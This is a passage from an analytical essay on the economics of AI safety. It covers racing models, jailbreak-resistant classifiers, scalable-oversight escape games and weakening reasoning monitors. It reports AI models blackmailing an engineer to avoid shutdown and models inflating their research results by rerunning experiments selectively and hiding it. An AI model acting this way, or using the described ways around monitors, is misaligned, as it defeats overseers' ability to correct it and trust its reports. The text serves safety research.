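If the company had kept the same system, a higher safety ceiling would have reduced the risk more than cutting the price of safety. But that larger reduction encourages a bigger increase in capability, which leaves the risk higher. The company reaches the limit of useful capability with enough safety to spare only if both changes happen together.

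Price cuts alone could never do that in this example. With a ceiling of φ = 0.5, even free methods leave half of the danger, and the company then chooses a capability of 1 and faces a 39% risk. Running the most capable system at less than the original 27% risk would require a φ of about 0.9 or more. This modifies the ceiling argument. Unless something else limits capability, a high ceiling is necessary for safety work to reduce risk, but raising the ceiling only part of the way can be worse than leaving it alone.

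The comparison from earlier sections, which holds capability fixed, is a good guide when companies cannot respond by building stronger systems, whether because they have reached a performance boundary, are already developing as fast as they can, or are limited by law. In these cases, both kinds of research keep their full gains. However, Modeling Cooperation points out that its model leaves out safety improvements that push the performance boundary outwards. Ceiling research could easily have this effect. For example, a way to control systems that were previously too dangerous to use would give companies a reason to build them.

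Safety gains are also more likely to last if they apply mainly to weaker systems. A company choosing between a well-understood system and a more powerful, dangerous one has less reason to choose the second if research has made only the first safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests this kind of research as a way to encourage states to use less powerful weapons. Cheaper monitoring for systems that companies already sell might therefore cause less risk compensation than a new method for much more capable systems. But if companies will build the more capable systems anyway, people will need the new method.

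Making safety cheaper also reduces risk if a company commits to a fixed sacrifice for safety, as in the model from Redwood Research. Capability research can then reduce risk too, by enlarging the safety budget.

Suppose the law caps risk at 1% and a company always builds the strongest system that meets the cap. When safety improves, the company builds a stronger system, and the risk returns to 1%. The public gets a more useful system rather than a safer one, at a risk it had already accepted. Cheaper safety methods can increase the permitted capability in this way only until the risk floor reaches 1%.

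### Can firms slow down without being forced to?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for AI companies to pace development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when firms that care only about profit would pace development without government intervention.

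The model has two firms, and each can develop at any speed from zero to one. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, which is below one, so a firm at full speed always advances faster than the threshold. Disaster is impossible while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible, and the danger stays the same or grows as that firm moves further past the threshold. A firm's profits grow at a rate u with its own capability and shrink at a rate v with its rival's. The firms can see each other's capability, and development costs nothing.

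The outcome depends on the effective hazard, λ, which is the constant level of danger that would make racing as profitable as it is under the real, changing danger.

- If λ is less than (1 − g)(u − v), both firms race, and they cannot sustain lasting restraint by playing strategies that depend only on the current state of the race.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(u − v) and (1 − g)u, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
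- If λ is greater than (1 − g)u, pacing is an equilibrium but unconditional racing is not.

In the middle range, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can make that happen alone. In an example with g = 0.5, u = 2, v = 1 and λ = 0.9, a firm with a small lead can slow down to stay at the safety threshold until its rival catches up. If the rival keeps racing throughout, slowing down lowers the leader's expected profits by only about 1.5% compared with racing from the start, but that is enough to make racing the better response.

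Faster safety progress encourages pacing, because a firm that races gains less ground over one that keeps to the threshold. But it may not eliminate the racing equilibrium, even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Fudenberg and Koh prove this for the case where danger is zero at the threshold and rises linearly above it.

We can apply their condition to the example above, with their discount rate of 3, to see how strong the effect is. When safety advances at half the firms' top speed, unconditional racing is an equilibrium if each unit of distance above the threshold adds less than about 7.5 to the hazard. This limit falls to just under 4.8 at nine-tenths of top speed, and toward 4 as safety approaches top speed. When safety advances faster, racing firms pull away from the threshold more slowly and spend longer where the danger is small, so the danger of racing shrinks along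 with its advantage.

Whether safety progress can eliminate the racing equilibrium depends on how the danger begins. If the hazard jumps to a fixed level as soon as a firm crosses the threshold, racing is dangerous from the start, and fast enough safety progress eliminates that equilibrium. Nobody knows whether the danger from AI would begin this way.

The model treats a rise in the threshold the same whether it comes from known methods getting cheaper or from new ones raising the ceiling. It also gives the firms no control over safety research and assumes that a system at the threshold is perfectly safe. If risk could not be reduced to zero, even firms that paced themselves perfectly would face some danger.

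Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can hide new systems for a while before deploying them, a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. When λ is in the middle range and the danger never gets too high, pacing can still work up to some maximum delay before deployment. Outside evaluators could shorten the delay by revealing firms' internal progress.

### A race between three laboratories

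*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a race weakens the effect of safety work. It uses the 18-month scenario from the earlier work on caps and deadlines, but with three laboratories racing.

Each of the three laboratories chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, one laboratory wins a prize equal to half the industry's final value, and laboratories that arrive earlier have better odds. The laboratories ignore what customers pay or gain along the way. The share of computing power for safety is set at 5%.

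Gan sets the speed of the race himself rather than deriving it from these assumptions. He chooses how much early arrival improves the odds so that racing laboratories devote 50% of their computing power to capability research, which gives the scenario's 75% chance of catastrophe. He then compares the race with a common rule that sets the same research share for every laboratory, chosen to maximize their combined value.

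Under the common rule, a laboratory will wait another month only if the delay reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025, which makes up for getting the benefits a month later. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of 0.083, which is 33 times as much. It counts only a third of the hazard it creates, which raises the requirement from 0.0025 to 0.0075, and the chance of taking the prize from a rival adds the remaining 0.075.

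The simple formula at the start of this section included only the shared loss and left out competition for the prize, which is the larger force in this race. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%. If instead each laboratory counted all the hazard from its own research but still competed for the prize, the risk would fall to 33%. The two forces multiply each other, so their separate contributions depend on which one we remove first. The prize matters less in a safer scenario where the race starts with a 25% risk, accounting on average for less than half of the gap between racing and the common rule.

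Gan then requires all three laboratories to spend more of their computing power on safety.

| Safety share | Research share in the race | Risk in the race | Risk under the common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% (the maximum) | 53.6% | 4.1% |

A fivefold increase in safety work lowers the risk by 21 percentage points. The reduction would be larger if the laboratories did not also put all their remaining resources into capability research. The comparison with the common rule suggests that, in this scenario, controlling the race lowers the risk far more than requiring more safety work within it.

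More productive safety research has a similar effect. If it produced knowledge 25% faster and the laboratories kept the same research share, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But the laboratories respond by racing faster, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tested, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. This risk compensation is partial and much weaker than in the model of one company with unlimited capability, so safety research is still well worth doing in such a race.

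Gan applies these results to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. If the accord led every laboratory to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the risk in the model would still be 53.6%. A promise by one laboratory to slow down would be a poor substitute for a common rule. If only one laboratory adopted the rule's research share, the others would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk would be 57%.

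The common rule reduces risk much less if society cannot wait. With a 5% safety share, it achieves a 5.8% risk only if the laboratories cut capability research to 0.06% of their computing power and take 69 months instead of 18. If the rule can delay them by at most 12 months, the lowest risk it can achieve by its own standard is 47%, which is not much lower than the 53.6% risk from letting them race with a 25% safety share.

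As in the earlier work, Gan's model has no risk floor, and delay helps only because safety researchers learn in the extra time. If they learned nothing, delay would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer, and even laboratories under a common rule would choose not to slow down.

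## Are today's methods limited by their price or by a ceiling?

Current safety methods show signs of being limited by both their price and a ceiling. The cost of one important safeguard fell by a factor of more than twenty in about a year, even as the safeguard became stronger. The evidence for a ceiling is less direct. In some cases, more of the same method stops helping, and some methods get weaker as the systems they supervise become more capable.

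### A safeguard that became cheaper and stronger

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are AI models that monitor conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts that some users design to get around a model's own safety training. A universal jailbreak works on most or all of the dangerous questions in a field. Anthropic trains the classifiers on example conversations that Claude writes from a list of rules. The rules might allow recipes for mustard, for example, but forbid recipes for mustard gas.

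Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that 183 people attacked for more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. But it was impractical because it refused too many harmless questions and needed too much computing power. A revised version cut the success rate of 10,000 automatically generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points, though the rise in refusals was not statistically significant. In a week-long public trial of this version, one participant found a universal jailbreak.

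In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then rebuilt the system in three steps. They paid people to attack each version and counted serious weaknesses, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the original | Serious weaknesses per 100,000 attempts | Share of real queries refused |
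|---|---|---|---|
| Original: separate checks on questions and answers | 100% | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 28% | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| A probe inside the model, then a stronger classifier | 3.5% | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The first change raised both the ceiling and the price. Some answers look harmless unless you've seen the question. The original checker read answers without the questions, so a larger version would have missed these too. A classifier that reads the whole exchange can catch them, but it cost 50% more to run.

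The second change did almost nothing except lower the price. It introduced a chain of monitors like the one Shah and colleagues suggest, in which only about 10% of conversations reach the stronger classifier. This version cost less than a fifth as much as the previous one, and testers found weaknesses at the same rate. Part of the saving came from newer underlying models and more efficient software.

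The third change, adding a linear probe, improved both. A linear probe applies a simple formula to numbers the model already computes while writing an answer. For one openly available model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a short piece of text), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the stronger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the finished system adds about 1% to the cost of running a model.

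The probe also helped because it made different mistakes from the classifiers. On about 7,000 recorded attacks, combining two separate classifiers of different sizes worked only slightly better than using one, whereas combining a classifier with the probe worked much better. This is what we would expect from Dung and Mai's argument about shared failures.

The improvement in robustness is less certain than the fall in cost. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the original design and one in 198,000 attempts on the final one. At the original rate, they would have found about 3.7 in the final trial on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs combined, which had eight weaknesses, compared with about 19 expected at the original rate. However, the questions and payments changed between trials. Expert testers outside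 the paid programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third design in the table, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

In the like-for-like comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The fall looks larger in Anthropic's comparison of the final 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025.

These classifiers protect against people who misuse a model. They were not designed to stop a misaligned model that has its own reasons to avoid detection, so their success is weak evidence about the ceiling for alignment. It does show that a project can change both the price and the ceiling within a year, and that different steps in the project can affect different ones.

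### Training that improves the test but not much else

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of dilemma, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

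| Extra training data | Amount | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons for the behaviour | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI doing the right thing in almost the same situation had surprisingly little effect. Examples in which the AI also explained its values worked much better. The researchers gave Claude extra instructions while it wrote these examples, then removed the instructions before training.

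The advice data looks least like the test. In the test, the model faces a dilemma and can use software tools to act. In the advice data, a person who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules asks the model what to do, and the model only replies. Training on the advice data still matched the best result with a twenty-eighth of the data. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. Claude rewrote each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and without that step the model still misbehaved 19% of the time.

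The researchers also ran an automated audit for many kinds of bad behaviour. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. A released model shows the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained partly on test-like cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic did not train on those cases.

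Whether direct training has reached a limit therefore depends on the measure. More data kept improving the score on the dilemmas, but tens of millions of tokens did little for behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where a different kind of data did better. Behaviour in unfamiliar situations is closer to what matters for catastrophic risk, since nobody can list in advance every situation a powerful system will meet. Direct training also makes the test less useful as a warning, because the score improves while the wider problem remains.

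The advice data was cheaper and worked better outside the test, so this project, like the classifiers, probably both lowered the cost of safety and raised the attainable ceiling. It would still count as progress within the low levels of the ten-level scale of alignment difficulty, because it improves training on examples but doesn't give people a way to check what they can't judge themselves.

Kutasov and colleagues also cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training on a large set of documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. In related experiments, the benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

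A similar approach worked less well for OpenAI. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents about AIs behaving either badly or well. The documents about bad behaviour made the model less aligned in situations close to those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, the choice of documents made little difference. The companies used different models and training methods, so one result does not refute the other, but a developer cannot assume that what worked for Claude will work elsewhere.

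Anthropic's own researchers remain doubtful about how widely such training works. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is the team's judgement, not a measurement, but the team studies the models' internals. The fixes Claude found for ten kinds of failure in Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) may also generalize poorly, because their reported success is on the benchmarks Claude was trying to improve.

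### Supervising a stronger system

A method can also become less effective because the system it supervises has improved. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gives early evidence that people can get useful help with this problem. People who worked with an unreliable chatbot did better on difficult tasks than the chatbot alone or people without it. The experiment did not show what happens as the gap in ability between overseer and system grows.

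Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied that gap with games between two AI players. The Guard tries to keep control, and the Houdini tries to get past it. Each model gets one rating as a Guard, G, and another as a Houdini, H, on the Elo scale used in chess. The Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give a 50% chance, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, using its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The results differed from game to game:

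- **Debate.** Two AI debaters argue opposite answers to a question, and the Guard judges who is right. On the main set of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them.
- **Backdoor Code.** The Houdini hides a harmful function in a program, and the Guard inspects the code. Houdinis improved quickly with general ability, and Guards hardly improved.
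- **Mafia.** One hidden player tries to eliminate five others, who try to identify it by discussion and voting. Both sides improved, and the Guards improved faster.
- **Wargames.** An AI in a simulated company tries to escape from a monitor, while a third model narrates the outcome. Only the Guards improved.

The Backdoor Code result is less alarming than it looks. Stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but the working ones were no harder for the Guard to spot. However, these backdoors only had to pass automated tests and were often obvious to humans, whereas real attackers can spread a harmful change over many files.

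Developers hope to supervise much more capable models by working in steps. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they calculate success rates of 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The rates fall further when the supervised systems are stronger.

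Their formula also shows how nested oversight can reach a limit that more steps cannot raise. Suppose that each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating as either player. D is the total gap in general ability, and A is the Guard's built-in advantage, measured in rating points when both players are equally capable. With n equal steps, all of which must succeed, the chance of success is

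[1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]^n

The next table uses invented values of D and A.

| Total gap, D | Guard's advantage, A | Success with one step | Best number of steps | Success with the best number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 50% | 2 | 58% |
| 800 | 400 | 9% | 4 | 33% |
| 1,600 | 400 | 0.1% | 8 | 11% |
| 1,600 | 800 | 1% | 9 | 78% |

Smaller steps are easier, but each one is another chance to fail. With an advantage of 400 points and a gap of 1,600, the success rate can't exceed 11%, however many steps are used. In the first three rows, doubling the gap squares the best success rate, so it falls from 58% to 33% and then to 11%. Adding steps is like spending more on a known method, and it can't raise the rate above this ceiling. A new form of oversight that doubled the Guard's advantage would raise the ceiling from 11% to 78%.

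The formula leaves out other ways to spend money, such as running several different checks at every step. The games are also simplified. For example, describing an escape to a narrator is much easier than carrying one out. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often real oversight would fail. The results are more useful for showing that the effect of rising capability depends on the task. Better overseers could keep the ceiling from falling if Debate were typical, but the ceiling would fall as both sides improved if Backdoor Code were.

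The success rate of oversight might also stop falling as AI systems become more capable. Engels and colleagues expect skill at a game to level off once a player has mastered it, as with noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. They saw this in a simple counting game, where the best models had all found the winning strategy. If oversight has a similar limit and overseers can reach it, a more capable system would gain no further advantage, but nobody knows whether real oversight resembles such a game.

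Later work has looked for guarantees that do not depend on overseers keeping up with the AI. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a method for AI agents already in use. It combines techniques that make an agent act cautiously with conformal methods, which use data to set a decision rule whose error rate stays below a chosen level. Such a guarantee would raise the safety ceiling for catastrophic risk only if the errors it limits include those that lead to catastrophe.

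### Low risk without strong safeguards

Today's models have not caused a catastrophe, and Evan Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most of the models he knew in 2025 fairly well aligned. This doesn't show that the ceiling is high, since a weak system can be safe because it can't do much damage, even if its safeguards would fail on a stronger one.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, came close to that conclusion about Anthropic. In August 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate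 for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR based this fairly brief review entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have concluded.

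Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) expresses more confidence that severe misalignment is absent than that the company could contain it. It rates unknown, severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour as "very unlikely", but rates the company's safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if such misalignment existed. It also lists among its limitations that dangerous capabilities might appear suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

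In the risk function, limited capability means a low δ0. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company's system has a δ0 of 0.1% and no useful safeguards, while another's has a δ0 of 10% and safeguards that remove 99% of it. Both systems have a 0.1% risk, so we couldn't tell from their safety records which company has effective safeguards. If each company then builds a system with a δ0 of 50% and its safeguards work as before, the first company's system has a 50% risk and the second's has a 0.5% risk.

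Reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers is a safeguard that is already becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Hiring more people to read the text would not reveal reasoning the model never wrote down, so this method's ceiling falls as models improve.

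Lindsey wants to respond with a different method, monitoring a model's internal activity directly, as the probe in Anthropic's classifiers does. Anthropic's interpretability team has meanwhile moved away from its long-term goal of taking networks apart until people fully understand them, which was one of the more ambitious ways to raise the ceiling. The team has not concluded that full understanding is impossible, but it now gives more weight to work that could help within 6 to 18 months, partly because models have already misbehaved towards real people and computer systems.

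### A floor on cost

Some loss of capability may be unavoidable when making a model safer. In *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) works out when a larger model would lose less capability for the same safety, and when the loss would remain at any size.

The theory treats the internal state of a neural network as a point in a space with d dimensions, where a larger d means a wider network. It assumes that concepts correspond to directions in that space. One direction represents safety, and each capability has a direction of its own. Alignment training shifts the network's state by a distance of at most B, because developers limit how far training can change the original model. For a single capability, the greatest possible gain in safety, S, is

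S = C·cos ω + sin ω·√(B² − C²)

- C is the change in the capability.
- ω is the angle between the safety direction and the capability direction.

If the directions are at right angles, a developer can get the full safety gain, B, without changing the capability at all. At other angles, the full gain changes the capability too. Young measures this overlap with a tax rate, τ, between 0 and 1. For one capability, τ is the square of cos ω. For several, it is the squared length of the part of the safety direction that lies within the space the capability directions span. The most safety a developer can add while leaving every capability unchanged is

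B·√(1 − τ)

At τ = 0.36, for example, a developer can get 80% of the maximum safety gain without affecting capability. At τ = 1, any gain in safety changes capability. Young describes this change as always a loss, but the formula implies a loss only when the two directions are opposed. If they point the same way, safety and capability rise together. Because the overlap is squared, τ is the same in both cases. A high τ therefore shows that safety and capability are hard to separate, but not whether improving safety reduces capability.

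Some of the overlap comes from lack of space. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions of unrelated concepts cannot all be at right angles. Young divides the tax rate into two parts:

τ = τ0 + R(d)

τ0 is the irreducible part, the sum of the squared overlaps between safety and the capabilities that are really related to it. R(d) comes from unrelated capabilities that overlap with safety only because space is short. If there are m of these and their directions are random, R(d) is about m/d.

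As an invented example, suppose safety has a true overlap of 0.6 with one capability, so τ0 is 0.36, and there are 100 unrelated capabilities. The main terms of the formula give a tax rate of 0.46 in a network with 1,000 dimensions and 0.37 in one with 10,000. The rate never falls below 0.36, however wide the network. The share of the maximum safety gain that is free rises from 73% in the smaller network to 79% in the larger, and approaches 80% as width increases further.

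Widening the network reduces the tax only if the number of unrelated capabilities grows more slowly than its width. If a network twice as wide also has twice as many of them, m/d stays the same and the tax does not fall.

Young suggests testing the theory by training the same kind of model at several widths and measuring the tax for each task. The theory predicts that as width increases, the tax on arithmetic and translation will keep falling, while the tax on persuasive writing and chemistry will level off. Persuading and manipulating people may depend on the same understanding of the reader, and knowledge of chemistry can help someone make either a medicine or a poison. The paper does not include this experiment. It shows that several earlier findings fit the theory, but Young does not count them as evidence because other theories would fit them too.

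The theory also makes the strong assumptions that safety corresponds to one or a few directions and that training changes the model only slightly. The m/d formula treats unrelated concepts as randomly arranged, although real networks organise what they learn. The theory describes average behaviour and does not cover attackers who search for the worst case, where Young expects the tax to be higher.

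Even if all this is right, τ0 sets a minimum on the ability lost to safety, not on the risk that remains. With a high τ0, a developer could still make a system safe by giving up some of its ability in chemistry. In the risk function, φ would be high and α low. A τ0 of zero would not guarantee safety either, because Young takes the safety direction as given. If researchers have chosen the wrong direction, they can move a model along it without reducing its abilities and leave the real danger in place, so the safety ceiling would be low even with no tax.

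### Why a plateau is not yet a ceiling

The attainable safety ceiling depends on all the methods developers know how to use, so a plateau in one method does not determine it. Suppose, for illustration, that training leaves 20% of dangers in place however much a developer spends on it, and that monitoring misses 30%. If the two fail independently, 6% of dangers get past both. That share rises to 20% if monitoring misses everything that training misses, and falls to zero if they never miss the same danger. φ could therefore be anywhere between 0.8 and 1, depending on how much their failures overlap, which developers cannot learn by testing each method alone.

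A single result also isn't enough to tell a low ceiling from a high price. Suppose current spending has removed half of the risk. Known methods might be able to remove only half (φ = 0.5) and already be close to that limit. Or they might be able to remove all of it (φ = 1), with the developer only at z = 0.69. If the developer doubled its spending, the share removed would stay near 50% in the first case and rise to 75% in the second.

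Kutasov and colleagues came close to this experiment when they roughly tripled their data on dilemmas with reasons. The first 29 million tokens cut the misbehaviour rate from 22% to about 3%. If the risk function applied with no floor, 85 million tokens would have cut it to about 0.06%, but the measured rate was about 1%. That could mean there is a floor of nearly 1%, or that the benefits of extra data shrink faster than the exponential curve assumes. Differences of about one percentage point were also within the experiments' error bars. The researchers expected more data to reduce the rate further.

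The 1% figure is a rate of bad behaviour in fictional dilemmas. The classifier trials measured successful attacks per attempt, and the oversight games measured wins. To convert any of these into a probability of catastrophe, we would need to know how often a real system will meet a dangerous situation, how often a failure there would lead to disaster, and whether the system behaves the same way when it suspects a test. No published study measures φ for catastrophic risk. Nobody can measure it directly, because that would require letting enough catastrophes happen to see how their frequency changes as developers spend more.

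## Can cheaper safety help to raise the ceiling later?

Cheaper safety doesn't raise today's ceiling, but it can help to raise the ceiling later if developers put the savings into research and that research finds better methods before anyone builds a more dangerous system. This is probably the best reply to the argument that work on making safety cheaper is wasted, because it accepts every step of the argument and rejects only the conclusion.

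### Three ways to use the savings

Safeguards that use less computing power leave more for other work. As an invented example, suppose a developer has 10 units of computing power for safety. It uses 8 to run safeguards and 2 for research on new methods, and each unit of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk floor, which starts at 10%. Two units lower the floor to 8.1%. If the safeguards come to need half as much computing power, the developer has 6 units for research, which lower the floor to 5.3%. If it gives the 4 spare units to customers or to capability research instead, the floor still ends up at 8.1%.

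This probably makes research look easier to speed up than it is, because extra computing power has diminishing returns, as in Gan's model of an AI laboratory. Researchers' time may also be scarcer than computing power. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, points out that working on well-specified problems leaves researchers less time for vaguer, riskier ideas, which need human judgement most.

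Cheaper safeguards also make it affordable to use AI systems for alignment research before anyone fully trusts them. The AI agents in that study cost about $22 an hour to run, and the whole project cost about $18,000. Suppose monitoring each agent closely enough to use it safely cost another $22 an hour. Then $18,000 would buy about 410 hours of work, or about 740 if monitoring became 90% cheaper. Any better safety method the agents found could raise the ceiling for the next model.

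Finally, a faster safeguard can free up time. A developer whose safety tests finish three months sooner can release its model early, or keep the original date and give researchers the extra months. Savings in money or usefulness can also free up time, but less directly. If a developer accepts a 20% slowdown for safety and its safeguards now cause only half of that, it could choose to slow development by the other half.

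### AI for AI safety

Using AI for safety research could matter most, because the results can make it safe to use better AI for the next round. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith describes a race between two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI systems help to build more capable systems, which are even better at that work. In the safety loop, people use AI systems that are already safe to improve safety methods, risk evaluation and capability restraint. These improvements let people safely use more capable systems, which can do more safety work.

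The safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or restrain it. If AI speeds up capability research while alignment research still depends mainly on human labour, developers will soon have systems outside their safety range, that is, more capable than they can safely build. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's best system has a capability of 100 and its safety range extends to 110. If capability grows by 10% a month and the safety range by 5%, the system leaves the range after about two months. A one-time 10% extension of the range would delay this by about two months. If the range also grew by 10% a month, the system would never leave it. Making safety cheaper therefore does much more good if it speeds up the safety loop than if it only extends the range once.

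Carlsmith thinks there may be a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but cannot disempower humanity, given the precautions people take. Cheaper safeguards can widen it, because a developer can afford more precautions and so use more capable systems. They can widen it only as far as known methods would allow with unlimited spending.

If developers can slow down only for a limited time, the best time may be when AI systems can use the delay for safety research. But Carlsmith does not think the case is conclusive. Slowing down earlier could give people practice and make later pauses easier. People also have good reason to doubt a developer who moves quickly toward dangerous capabilities while promising to slow down just before reaching them.

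The sweet spot, in which AI systems can help with safety but cannot yet take over, may never occur, or capability might advance so fast that it is too short to matter. Even if it is long, people might fail to get good safety work out of the systems. Carlsmith reports that MIRI's leaders, at least in early 2024, thought humanity should find ways to make people smarter before attempting technical alignment. If they are right, cheap safeguards for AI systems that do research will not raise the ceiling, and only capability restraint can provide the time needed for human enhancement.

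In a comment under the essay, John Wentworth objects that the idea of a safety range hides large differences. A company that did everything right might be able to safely deploy a far more capable system than a real company with ordinary coordination failures would. Survival also depends on every developer staying within its own range. One company's successful safety loop protects people from another company's system only if the first company shares its methods and the other uses them.

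### The helpers must already be safe enough

The reply works only if the ceiling argument is false for the models that do the research, meaning that known methods can bring their risk below the acceptable level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model useful for alignment research has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe without safeguards, and the acceptable level is 1%. Known methods must then be able to remove more than half of the risk. If they can remove only 40%, making them cheaper won't make the model safe enough to use.

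Making safeguards cheaper can therefore help to make a later system safe, even if the lower cost doesn't benefit that system directly. Cheaper safeguards let the developer use the weaker model for the research needed to raise the later system's ceiling.

Some models might meet this condition for now, since METR found that the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because their capabilities were limited. But the capabilities that make a model a good researcher could also make it dangerous. Carlsmith calls this one of the three most fundamental objections to AI for AI safety. The others are that people may be unable to evaluate the AI's work, and that an AI seeking power may deliberately do safety work badly while doing capability work well.

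### Can AI make the necessary discoveries?

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested whether models can make a discovery in machine learning by themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training technique and gave each 3,000 hours of chip time. They compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method or had internet access. Each had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next.

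Neither model came close to matching the human method's improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of it on a generous assessment, but its technique made training much slower. After Epoch AI adjusted for the slowdown and excluded gains from outside the scope of the task, the figure was 15%. Fable 5 produced no real improvement.

Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. They had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score, although their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left its repeats out. Both models also overstated how original their techniques were.

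Newer models did not fully succeed either, even though they had probably seen the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. Their difficulties suggest that carrying out an idea, not just having one, is still hard for AI. However, Owen and Bye tested only one discovery, and they describe recent progress as exceptionally fast.

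Another study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, found that agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed direction. When criticized, they added caveats to their findings and continued with unpromising work. If the ceiling is low because a basic idea is missing, agents that work like this seem unlikely to find it.

Poor research ability slows both of Carlsmith's loops, so it does not by itself put safety behind. Inflated results may do more harm to safety research. Epoch AI could rerun the training and compare the scores with those of a method known to work. Researchers trying to raise the safety ceiling have no such method, and often can't measure success directly.

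### Results on alignment research

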